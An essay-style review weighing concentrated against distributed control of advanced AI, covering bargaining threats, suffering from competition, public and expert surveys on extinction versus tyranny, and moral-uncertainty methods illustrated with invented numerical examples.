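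Bargaining can fail without a threat of torture. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Fanaticism makes such failures more likely, because people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more than his promises. Retaliation could then prolong the suffering. If South had programmed its AI to take revenge on beings that North cared about, a single refusal could start a long series of punishments. A 2025 research agenda by Taylor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Althaus and colleagues summarize, lists spite, vengefulness and a readiness to make large threats among the traits that would make an AI system dangerous in this way.

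Nobody has seen advanced AI systems bargain over stakes like these. They might be much better than governments at finding compromises or at proving what they intend to do. But intelligence alone would not prevent the disaster in the example, because North and South each act sensibly given what they know.

### Suffering as a by-product of competition

Competitors can cause suffering without wishing anyone harm, as in DiGiovanni's example of factory farming. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Competition was not the only cause, since the Soviet Union built factory farms without private companies competing to sell meat.

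Digital workers could be the next case if they can suffer, which is unsettled. One reply to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes a scenario in which painful training is the most effective way to make AI systems obey. There is no evidence for this, but if it were true, companies would have a strong reason not to look closely at what their systems felt.

Suppose a company sells a service for $100 that costs it $97 to provide, and painless training would raise its costs by 5 percent. If it alone made the change, it would lose nearly $2 on every sale, but if every company had to change, they could all raise their prices and survive. A single ruler could order the change immediately. But he would also save the 5 percent by doing nothing, and if he didn't care about the suffering, nobody else could offer a kinder alternative.

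Suffering that is only a by-product should at least be easier to prevent than deliberate cruelty. In the same discussion, Althaus notes that altruists could pay selfish companies to use slightly less efficient methods that cause much less suffering. They would find it much harder to make such a deal with a ruler who wanted his victims to suffer. Trade also needs at least two parties who own something, so it would work better if power were divided.

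### Comparing the dangers

The sources of suffering differ in likelihood, in scale and in how easily anybody could stop them.

| Source of suffering | How likely? | How large? | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel sole ruler | Unlikely for a typical ruler, more likely if ruthless people tend to win | Potentially everything he can reach | Probably not |
| A cruel ruler among many | Likely that at least one exists if there are many | Limited to his territory, which could still be vast | Neighbors, if they are able and willing |
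| Threats and retaliation | Depends on how well rivals can bargain | As large as the threatener chooses to make it | Before the commitment, but perhaps not afterward |
| By-products of production | Fairly likely if the workers can suffer | Grows with the economy | Yes, through rules, payments or better technology |

Divided power has an advantage in most of these cases because it is easier to correct, but threats could cancel that advantage. Suppose a sadist who controlled the whole world would create 100 units of suffering. If a sole ruler has a 1 percent chance of being a sadist, that ruler creates 1 unit on average. A hundred rulers who divide the world and each have the same chance of being a sadist would also create 1 unit on average, or 0.5 if their neighbors prevent half of it. But a 5 percent chance of a conflict that creates 20 units would add another 1. Divided power would then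 create 1.5 units on average, so concentrated power would be better in this example.

The result changes if the chance of such a conflict is below 2.5 percent. It also changes if the struggle for sole control raises the chance of a sadist to 3 percent, because concentration would then produce 3 units. Two people who want only to minimize extreme suffering could therefore reasonably support opposite policies. Most people would also count other harms, such as deaths in a war.

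### Agreements against cruelty

The best hope of reducing both dangers is probably for several powers to share control and agree to forbid cruelty everywhere. Althaus and colleagues propose that any lasting settlement after advanced AI include a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Each power could otherwise live as it liked. A ban limited to deliberate cruelty would leave factory farms and painful AI training legal, so those would need separate rules.

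The ban would have to be credible to deter threats. In the example, North lost only 2 by carrying out the threat. Suppose other powers were certain to impose a penalty that raised this loss to 20. If South gave in half the time, North would have an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 10, so it would have no reason to make the threat. The penalty has to be certain and widely known in advance, because it is useless once North has set up a system that it can't recall.

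Althaus and his co-authors see problems with both of the usual ways to share power. If each power has complete authority over its own territory, fanatics can do whatever they like in theirs. If all the powers vote on everything, fanatics can trade their votes for harmful concessions, and requiring large majorities may let them block good proposals. A narrow ban avoids some of these problems because the powers would have to agree on only one subject.

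Somebody would still have to inspect data centers and stop violators, and a single agency strong enough to do this could become a tyrant. Joint inspection by several powers, each contributing part of the force, would be safer but slower, and some of them might refuse to act against an ally. AI systems trained to refuse to torment anyone would help against both sadists and extortionists, though a fanatic who controlled the training could omit that refusal.

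An agreement may also have to come early because, as DiGiovanni notes, civilizations that have settled distant star systems may be too far apart to coordinate. A ban that governments could enforce on Earth might be impossible to enforce on a ruler several light-years from any neighbor.

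## How people rank these outcomes when asked

Most of these arguments come from philosophers and AI researchers, who may judge the outcomes differently from everyone else. Surveys give some evidence of how widely others share their judgments. But most surveys compare only two outcomes, or ask which problem deserves the most effort, and that need not be the worst one.

### Extinction and near-extinction

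Parfit guessed that most people would reject his view that killing the last survivors of a war is far worse than killing everyone else. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of this on 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference "in terms of badness" was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everybody dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

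Only 23 percent did so when asked this plain question. Other participants got altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, they read that humanity would reach a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", even after losing 80 percent of its people. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

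| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Plain | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and reminder results fit this conclusion, but the American sterility result was too close to the plain one to add much support.

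In the plain version, it is left open whether the survivors would recover, so someone who doubted that they would could share all of Parfit's values and still answer as most people did. In the utopian version, respondents are told that recovery and a wonderful future are guaranteed, which removes this reason. The jump from 23 to 77 percent therefore needn't mean that anyone's values changed. The people who resisted even the utopian version, about a quarter of the British sample and a third of the American one, are more likely to disagree with Parfit about values.

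The percentages leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. They made up 17 percent of the British group and 34 percent of the Oxford students who got the plain question. Some may have misread the question. Others may have thought an empty world better than a devastated one, and their answers would especially interest anyone studying suffering-focused views.

None of the versions mentioned tyranny, so the study is evidence about R, the value of a conflict with survivors, but not about L, the value of a permanent dystopia.

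### How much happiness makes up for suffering

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) came closer to the question of permanent dystopia by asking when a world containing terrible suffering is better than no world at all. Some of their 474 American participants imagined 1,000 people who were either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. Their average answer was about 76 percent, or roughly three happy people for every unhappy one. The other participants imagined that everyone's life contained the same mixture of both feelings, and on average they said people would have to be happy about 75 percent of the time.

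Participants seem to count suffering about three times as much as happiness, though they may instead have thought that torture feels worse than love feels good. To check, the researchers gave another 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. The table compares their average answers with those a classical utilitarian would give, and shows the extra weight on suffering (k) that each answer implies.

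| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Classical utilitarian's answer | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 1% | About 160 |

People seem to give suffering two or three times the weight of equally strong happiness. With a k of 2.6, the mild dystopia described earlier (60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering) is still slightly better than an empty world, and the cruel one (90 and 60) is far worse. But no single k fits all four rows. Many participants probably felt that a comfortable majority should be happy and adjusted this only a little for how happy or unhappy people were. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how they would judge a world where one person in a thousand was in agony and the rest were mildly content.

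People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study in which Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people when they would push a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. People may demand a higher ratio when they would be responsible for the suffering than when they only judge a world that already exists. In another small survey the Center cites, about 45 percent of 99 people said no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering.

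Caviola and his colleagues also found that people think adding happy people to the world is good and adding unhappy people is bad. This counts against the Asymmetry, the view that adding happy lives is at best neutral. Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in the finding because he expected the answers to depend on which other populations people could choose. Participants also preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average happiness, even though it also increased total suffering. This result is a reason to be careful about public rankings of dystopias.

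### People who work on these risks

In March 2025 the EA Forum, a website used mainly by effective altruists, held a week of debate on the statement that, "on the margin", lowering the risk of "our extinction" is a better use of effort than improving the futures in which we survive. Voters placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

The definitions made this quite different from asking whether extinction is worse than tyranny. The organizer, Tremlett (2025), explained in *Announcing* that "our" covered all intelligent life from Earth, like Bostrom's "humanity", so it would not count as extinction if flourishing AI systems replaced humans. An immortal dictator counted as one of the bad futures to avoid, which was the other side of the debate. "On the margin" meant that voters should consider where one more talented person or funder would do the most good.

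Many voters gave reasons that had little to do with how bad each outcome would be. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Buck wrote that improving good futures was probably more important, but that extra effort on it would achieve much less. Angelina Li leaned slightly towards improving the future because some projects to do so seemed so neglected. Matthew Barnett thought it extremely unlikely that all intelligent life, including AI systems, would disappear in the next several decades. Konrad Kozaczek did compare the outcomes, and thought avoiding futures full of extreme suffering was even more important than avoiding extinction.

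Two people with the same priorities could also vote differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the risk from AI deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, because he expected intelligent life to continue after most AI takeovers. William Kiely ignored the definition, used "extinction" in its ordinary sense, and voted for the statement. Greg Colbourn, who put the chance of extinction within five years above 50 percent unless people did more to prevent it, complained that the votes meant little without each voter's estimate.

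In one comment on the announcement, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did rank outcomes by value. He put a human dictatorship below a world about as democratic as today's but above human extinction. He put an AI takeover below extinction, and various s-risks at the bottom. He called this a guess, and he didn't say how cruel or lasting the dictatorship would be. He also ranked an AI takeover below the destruction of all life on Earth, based on a forecast that aliens might otherwise settle the same region of space and would probably have values closer to ours than the AI's would be.

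A survey MacAskill ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 suggests that some specialists now rank concentrated power first. In a reply to Hutchinson, he reported asking participants to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned power-seeking AI |
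| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decisions |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after artificial general intelligence |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation without any causal contact) |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical. The ranking also doesn't imply that respondents thought tyranny worse than an AI takeover. He estimated that this community puts perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labor into AI safety as into power concentration. If an extra person's impact falls in proportion to the number already working on a problem, someone could think AI takeover ten times as important and still want the next person to work on power concentration.

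A much larger survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 73 percent thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and the same share said so about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Researchers therefore worry about both tyranny and disorder, but their concern could reflect either how bad they think these outcomes are or how likely. The survey's main question about extinction also combined it with the similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so we can't tell from the answers which outcome respondents considered worse.

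### Badness, likelihood and priority

Members of the public often think extinction is both likely and bad without wanting governments to put it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In that poll, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

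In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied these three judgments separately among American and Chinese participants. Around two thirds of the Americans and 70 percent of the Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. The median American thought it was 5 percent likely, and the median Chinese participant 15 percent. The median American said it would have to be 30 percent likely to deserve the very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent.

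Americans gave extinction risk lower priority when they compared it with other issues. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked extinction risk among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In another experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before it deserved top priority. This made the larger scale of extinction more obvious, and the median likelihood they required to give extinction top priority fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare and other issues than the control group did. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change priorities either,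 though it lowered people's estimates of how likely extinction was.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, though they don't rule out that beliefs play some part. If priorities are fixed, what someone wants the government to do could be a very misleading guide to which outcome they think is worst.

### A survey that separates values from forecasts

A survey could measure L by asking people to trade one risk against another. Suppose one program would remove a 10 percent chance that everyone dies painlessly next year, and another would remove a chance q of a world dictatorship that never ends. Otherwise, the future is long and good. Participants choose the q that makes the two programs equally valuable, and then L = 1 − 0.1/q.

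| Chance of dictatorship that makes the programs equal | Implied L |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 5% | −1 |
| 1% | −9 |

Participants should also be able to answer that any chance of dictatorship, however small, would be worse than the chance of extinction. Otherwise, people with strict threshold views would have to invent a number. Researchers must specify how the dictator's subjects live and whether AI systems or other life survive human extinction. They could describe a comfortable regime to some groups and a cruel one to others, and vary whether it lasts fifty years or forever, to see how much people object to cruelty and how much to permanence.

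A survey needs more than one question to measure R, the value of a war, because R includes a forecast of recovery. Suppose two people both value a war followed by full recovery at 0.95 and a war followed by permanent ruin at 0.1. If one thinks recovery has a 70 percent chance and the other thinks it has a 30 percent chance, their values of R are about 0.70 and 0.36. If both have an L of −0.5, the first should choose diffusion and the second should choose concentration in the earlier worked example. If a survey asked only how bad the war would be, readers could mistake this difference in forecasts for a disagreement about values.

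Participants would then divide 100 points among the four outcomes, once for a world with concentrated AI power and once for a world where it is spread out. To measure tractability, researchers could ask them to estimate how many points an extra billion dollars would take off each danger. The researchers could look up current spending themselves. Finally, participants would say which policy they preferred, and the researchers would compare this with the policy implied by their other answers. When the two differed, the researchers could point out the conflict and ask participants which answer they wanted to change. Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that such conflicts would be common.

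People also respond weakly to large differences in numbers. Caviola and colleagues mention a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. To check for this, the survey could give half the participants a 1 percent chance of extinction and the other half a 10 percent chance. The first group's answers about dictatorship should then be about a tenth as large as the second group's. If both groups gave similar answers, the survey wouldn't be measuring L.

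## Choosing when unsure which ranking is right

Some people who took such a survey would struggle to give a single answer. They might think life under a permanent tyranny would probably be worth living, but accept that those who call it far worse than extinction could be right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It can remain even when someone knows exactly what would happen under each policy.

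Suppose a minister must choose between concentration and diffusion in the earlier worked example. She accepts its invented probabilities and sets R, the value of a war with survivors, at 0.9. She is unsure only about L, the value of a permanent dystopia. Concentration's advantage is then 0.08L − 0.011. Her credence in each view is her confidence that it is correct.

| View of permanent dystopia | Credence | L | Concentration's advantage |
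|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tolerable | 75% | 0.6 | 0.037 |
| As bad as a flourishing future is good | 20% | −1 | −0.091 |
| Vastly worse than extinction | 5% | −100 | −8.011 |

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method is to act on the view with the highest credence, so the minister would choose concentration. She wouldn't have to compare the views with each other.

But her choice could then depend on how she divides up the views. If she split the tolerable view into five versions, with values of L from 0.5 to 0.7 and a credence of 15 percent each, the most likely single view would be the one with L at −1, and she would have to switch to diffusion even though her beliefs had practically not changed. She could avoid this by choosing the policy that is most likely to be right, which is concentration however she counts the versions.

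Both methods ignore how much is at stake. Choosing diffusion loses 0.037 if the tolerable view is correct, while choosing concentration loses more than 200 times as much if the most pessimistic view is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example in which ignoring the stakes seems reckless. Susan has to choose between three options without knowing whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems sensible, though she is certain that it isn't the best.

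### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and his co-authors recommend treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given moral view. The minister calculates expected choiceworthiness in the same way as expected value, using her credences in the views as the probabilities. For concentration's advantage over diffusion, this gives

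0.75 × 0.037 + 0.20 × (−0.091) + 0.05 × (−8.011) ≈ −0.39

She should therefore choose diffusion. Without the third term, the sum would be about 0.01, slightly in favor of concentration, so her choice depends on a view she thinks has only a one in twenty chance of being correct.

Some philosophers object that moral uncertainty shouldn't guide action in this way. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) cites Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden as defending the view that what people ought to do doesn't depend on their moral credences, even if it does depend on their beliefs about facts. This view has some appeal, since a sincere fanatic who is certain that heretics deserve torture still ought not to torture them. By the same reasoning, if L is really 0.6, the minister ought to choose concentration, whatever doubts she has.

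This may be true in one sense of "ought", but it doesn't help someone who has to decide without knowing L. MacAskill and colleagues compare her to someone betting on the thousandth digit of pi. The digit could not have been different, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay only about 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7. They also describe a woman who thinks it wrong to eat animals that are persons and isn't sure whether chickens are. She can't tell if her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken.

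The minister's doubts are probably mixed in the same way. She may take an L of −100 seriously partly because she fears that a sadist will seize power, which is a factual worry, and partly because she isn't sure how much weight to give to suffering. Separating the two would be very hard, and counting only one would be strange.

### Comparing units between views

Her calculation makes the questionable assumption that a flourishing future has a value of 1 on every view, including the most pessimistic one. This choice of scale matters only when someone adds up several views instead of holding a single value of L.

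She could instead assume that the two pessimistic views agree about how bad a dystopia is, and give it a value of −1 on both. On the most pessimistic view, a flourishing future would then be worth only 0.01. Extinction would still be worth 0, and a dystopia would still be a hundred times as bad as a flourishing future is good. But concentration's disadvantage on that view would shrink from 8.011 to about 0.08, and the total would become 0.006 in favor of concentration. On the original scale, someone with this view cares far more about suffering than other people do, while on the new scale they care far less about happiness. The value of L alone doesn't determine which description is right.

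MacAskill and his colleagues find the same problem when they compare total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by happiness per person. If choices in a world with one inhabitant are assumed to matter equally under both theories, total utilitarianism will determine nearly every real decision about population, but if the same assumption is made for a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism will.

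They think such comparisons are often meaningful, because people have intuitions about them. For views that can't be compared, they propose rescaling each one so that its values for the available options have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the values are. This is meant to give equally credible views equal influence. With only two options, rescaling makes the difference in value between them the same size on every view, so only the credences matter. These favor concentration by 0.75 to 0.25, so the minister should choose it.

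The philosopher Ted Lockhart made an earlier proposal, which treats the difference between the best and worst options as equal on every moral view. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that sort nearly everything into right and wrong. In their example, someone is almost certain of a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, but gives 1 percent credence to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. If the rule covers all possible decisions, a single lie counts as much as those 10 billion lives, so this person should refuse to lie even to a murderer at the door.

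Equal variance also has a drawback when it is applied separately to each decision, as MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer. Even if two policies differed by only one in a billion in their risk of tyranny, the most pessimistic view would have as much influence as it does when the difference is eight percentage points. They reply that if views can't be compared, there is no fact about whether a decision matters more on one view than on another. But a minister who believes that tyranny might be a hundred times as bad as she thinks has already made that comparison, and she should not use a scaling that ignores it.

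### Parliaments and bargains

Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The minister's parliament would have 75 delegates for the tolerable view, 20 for the view with an L of −1 and five for the most pessimistic view. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, say that the delegates should negotiate as if a lottery will decide, with each policy's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. In fact the policy with the most votes wins, but the delegates must not know this, or a majority would have no reason to compromise.

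Suppose there is a third policy, a possible compromise, under which several states share control of the most capable AI. It has a 78 percent chance of a good future, 3 percent of permanent dystopia, 7 percent of extinction and 12 percent of a war with survivors.

| Value of L | Concentration | Shared control | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.872 |
| −1 | 0.749 | 0.858 | 0.840 |
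| −100 | −9.151 | −2.112 | −1.140 |

The 75 delegates slightly prefer concentration. But without a deal, they expect a 75 percent chance of concentration and a 25 percent chance of diffusion, which they value at about 0.900. They value shared control at 0.906, so they accept it. The other delegates also prefer shared control to this gamble.

But such parliaments can be inconsistent. For example, one view might rank a ban on advanced AI first, then concentration, then diffusion. Another might rank concentration first, then diffusion, then a ban. A third might rank diffusion first, then a ban, then concentration. If the three views are equally likely, two thirds of the delegates would prefer a ban to concentration, two thirds concentration to diffusion, and two thirds diffusion to a ban. A government that compared the policies two at a time could keep switching between them without settling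 on one. Newberry and Ord note that considering all decisions together would avoid the problem but be impossibly complicated in practice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the compromise more exact by borrowing the Nash bargaining solution from economics. Let u be an option's value on a view, d that view's value for what happens if bargaining fails, and p the credence in the view. The method is to find the option with the largest product of

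(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

Multiplying all of one view's values by 100 doesn't change which option ranks first, so the views need no common unit. If d is the worst available result on each view, concentration scores zero because it gains nothing on the two pessimistic views, and diffusion scores zero because it gains nothing on the tolerable view. Shared control improves on the worst result on all three views and has the highest score.

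With only the two original policies, the solution is a lottery with a 75 percent chance of concentration. Few people would want a government to settle the future of the world that way. Bargaining is easier to accept when there are resources to divide. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers a version in which each view receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to credence. A charitable foundation with the minister's credences might then spend 5 percent of its budget on preventing the cruelest dystopias. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash method can rate a suitably weighted coin flip for the whole budget as just as good as dividing it, which isn't what people who favor dividing it want.

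They also find that the result can depend on whether someone considers two decisions separately or together, and that it's unclear what "failed bargaining" between moral views would mean. They tentatively conclude that the method is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

The methods give the minister quite different advice.

| Method | Two policies | Shared control also available |
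|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | Concentration | Concentration |
| Expected choiceworthiness, original scale | Diffusion | Diffusion, narrowly |
| Equal variance | Concentration | Shared control |
| Moral parliament | Concentration | Shared control |
| Nash bargaining | Lottery, 75% concentration | Shared control |

### When an extreme view decides everything

On the original scale, expected choiceworthiness favors diffusion over concentration even if the minister's credence in an L of −100 is much lower than 5 percent. If she keeps her other two credences in the same proportion, a credence of about one in 800 is enough, or about one in 80,000 for an L of −10,000. Philosophers call it swamping, or fanaticism, when an unlikely view dominates a decision because so much would be at stake if it were true.

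The problem becomes worse when a view gives something infinite weight, as strict threshold views do with extreme suffering. Even a one in a million credence in such a view would make concentration infinitely bad. But diffusion also carries some risk of a cruel dystopia, so it would be infinitely bad too, and the method could not rank one above the other.

One reply is that moral value has limits. Forethought observes that if goodness has a ceiling, a small enough chance of a wonderful outcome can never justify a large and certain loss. Value would also need a floor to keep bad outcomes from swamping the decision. In the minister's case, concentration would be the better policy only if the floor were above about −2.25, so a floor of −10 would still favor diffusion. A floor also has the ugly consequence that once a dystopia is nearly as bad as possible, torturing another trillion people hardly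 makes it worse.

She could instead ignore views with tiny credences. But any cutoff would be arbitrary, and she could push a view below it by splitting the view into several versions. More importantly, 5 percent isn't tiny. A government would withdraw a medicine if there were a 5 percent chance that it was lethal. If the minister gives a 5 percent credence to an L of −100 on her original scale, it seems reasonable to let that decide her choice. The figure of −100 is the weaker part of her calculation, because she has little way of checking it.

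Bargaining makes swamping less likely because a view doesn't gain influence by multiplying all its values. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that an unlikely view could still prevail if a failure to reach agreement would be disastrous according to the likelier view and only slightly bad according to the unlikely one.

Swamping may be impossible to avoid without some other fault. Newberry and Ord report that Nick Beckstead showed every way of handling uncertainty either lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate, rules out accepting very slightly worse odds for an enormously larger prize, or produces circular rankings. MacAskill and his colleagues note that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, since there is always some small chance of an astronomically good or bad result. Swamping is therefore a poor reason to reject their method in particular, though it remains a problem.

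### Large populations

Swamping can also favor optimistic views. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows that as more lives are at stake, maximizing expected moral value increasingly favors what the total view recommends, even if we think that view is unlikely to be true. The same holds for critical-level views, which count a new life as an improvement only if its happiness is above a certain level. Greaves and Ord think everyone should be uncertain about these theories, because philosophers have proved that any theory of population has some counterintuitive implication.

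Suppose a total view counts 10¹⁶ future people, another view counts only the eight billion people alive today, and saving one life is equally important on both. With 1 percent credence in the total view, the future people contribute 10¹⁴ expected lives. The other view contributes about eight billion, less than a ten-thousandth as much.

This could reverse the minister's choice. Suppose she moves five percentage points of credence from the tolerable view to a total view on which a flourishing future is worth 1,000 and a dystopia 600, because both contain enormous numbers of lives worth living. On that view, concentration's advantage is 37. The expected total rises from −0.39 to about +1.46, so concentration becomes the better policy.

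A high value for good futures doesn't always have this effect. If a dystopia were worth 0 on this total view instead of 600, concentration would score 11 lower than diffusion, because diffusion preserves slightly more good futures when R is 0.9, and the case for diffusion would be even stronger. The first version favors concentration because life under a dystopia keeps much of its value. If one view values the future at thousands and another at minus thousands, the result depends mainly on which number the minister happened to make larger in magnitude.

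### Delay

Because no method is clearly best, it makes sense to look for policies that are acceptable on several views, such as delay. Delay might let a government learn more about L, or find a safer policy, before it does something it can't undo. Forethought suggests postponing artificial general intelligence through international regulation or limits on computing, and temporarily banning space settlement.

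The value of waiting depends on what the minister would otherwise do. If she would choose diffusion now, learning the correct value of L would change her decision only if it turned out to be 0.6, so the information is worth 0.75 × 0.037, or about 0.03. If she would choose concentration now, the information is worth about 0.42, because it could prevent a much larger mistake. In the first case, a delay that shifted more than about three percentage points of probability from good futures to extinction wouldn't be worth it, even if it was certain to reveal the answer.

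Delay probably wouldn't reveal which ranking is right. Philosophers have argued about these questions for decades, though research on how dictatorships behave or whether software can suffer might narrow the range of L. Delay also fails if a rival keeps building, and enforcing it on everyone may require the kind of central power the minister was trying to avoid.

### Powers that expire

Governments could also create a strong central authority for a limited time. Forethought proposes that major international laws and treaties lapse unless the parties approve them again. But the authority may end while the danger remains, and a hostile state could wait for it to expire.

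The worse failure is an authority that refuses to give up power. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years, but by 1937 the Nazis controlled the parliament, which renewed it. An expiry date is useful only if the people who decide on renewal are independent and somebody can enforce their decision. An authority with an AI army might stay in power without holding a vote.

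Even someone with an L of −100 should prefer a temporary authority to diffusion if it had the same risks of extinction and war as concentration and less than about a 2 percent chance of becoming a permanent dystopia. In the worked example, that chance was 10 percent under concentration.

### Sharing control

Shared control can reduce the risk of abuse, but it may block action in an emergency. Suppose three states hold keys to an AI system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to abuse it. If using the system requires all three keys, the chance of abuse is 0.1 percent. But if each state also has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to stop an attack, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will refuse. Requiring two of the three keys makes the chance of each failure about 3 percent.

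These figures assume that the states decide independently. Shared control would protect people much less if one state could bribe or threaten another, or if all three governments relied on the same AI advisers. It also takes time to negotiate, and a state that expects to win a race alone has little reason to join.

### Ruling out the worst outcomes

An agreement can rule out the outcomes each side fears most without settling their other disagreements. States could forbid the torture of digital minds, AI systems that enforce a dead ruler's orders, and the release of models that help make pathogens. A ban on torture could be worth almost any sacrifice to someone who fears extreme suffering, and someone who thinks most dystopias would be tolerable gives up very little by accepting it.

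If a reliable ban raised the most pessimistic value of L from −100 to −2, concentration and diffusion would have almost exactly the same expected choiceworthiness for the minister. The ban would not count as an improvement under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, because a dystopia would be just as likely as before.

The main difficulty is that a tyrant could repeal the ban. Developers would have to build its restrictions into AI systems before anyone took power, in a way that a tyrant couldn't remove. A rule that nobody can change is itself a form of lock-in, so a badly written ban could do permanent damage. A narrow rule against deliberate torture carries less of this risk than a detailed moral code.

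### Moral trade

People who are each certain of different views can also compromise. In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares this to two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch. They can swap and both be happier without agreeing about which lunch is better. People with different moral views can likewise exchange actions so that each thinks the result is morally better.

For example, Anna most fears extinction and Ben most fears tyranny. Anna wants inspectors in every large data center, and Ben wants an independent court that can shut the inspectorate down. On their own separate scales, the two measures have these values:

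| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | +10 | −3 |
| Independent court | −2 | +8 |
| Both | +8 | +5 |

If Anna and Ben can each veto the other's proposal, neither measure passes alone, but they both gain by passing the two together. They don't have to agree on how bad tyranny is or compare Anna's units with Ben's.

Trades like this can do harm, since the court might stop an inspection that would have prevented a disaster. They also give people a reason to lie or make threats. Ben could pretend to hate inspections more than he does to get a stronger court, or threaten to do something Anna finds abhorrent so that she makes concessions. Some people won't trade at all because they believe no benefit could justify even a slightly higher risk of extreme suffering.

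A trade can fail because of its timing, even when both people are honest. If the inspections begin at once and the court opens ten years later, Anna's side benefits first, and by the time the court is due to open, it may have the power to cancel it. Ben would be wise to insist that the court open before the inspections begin.
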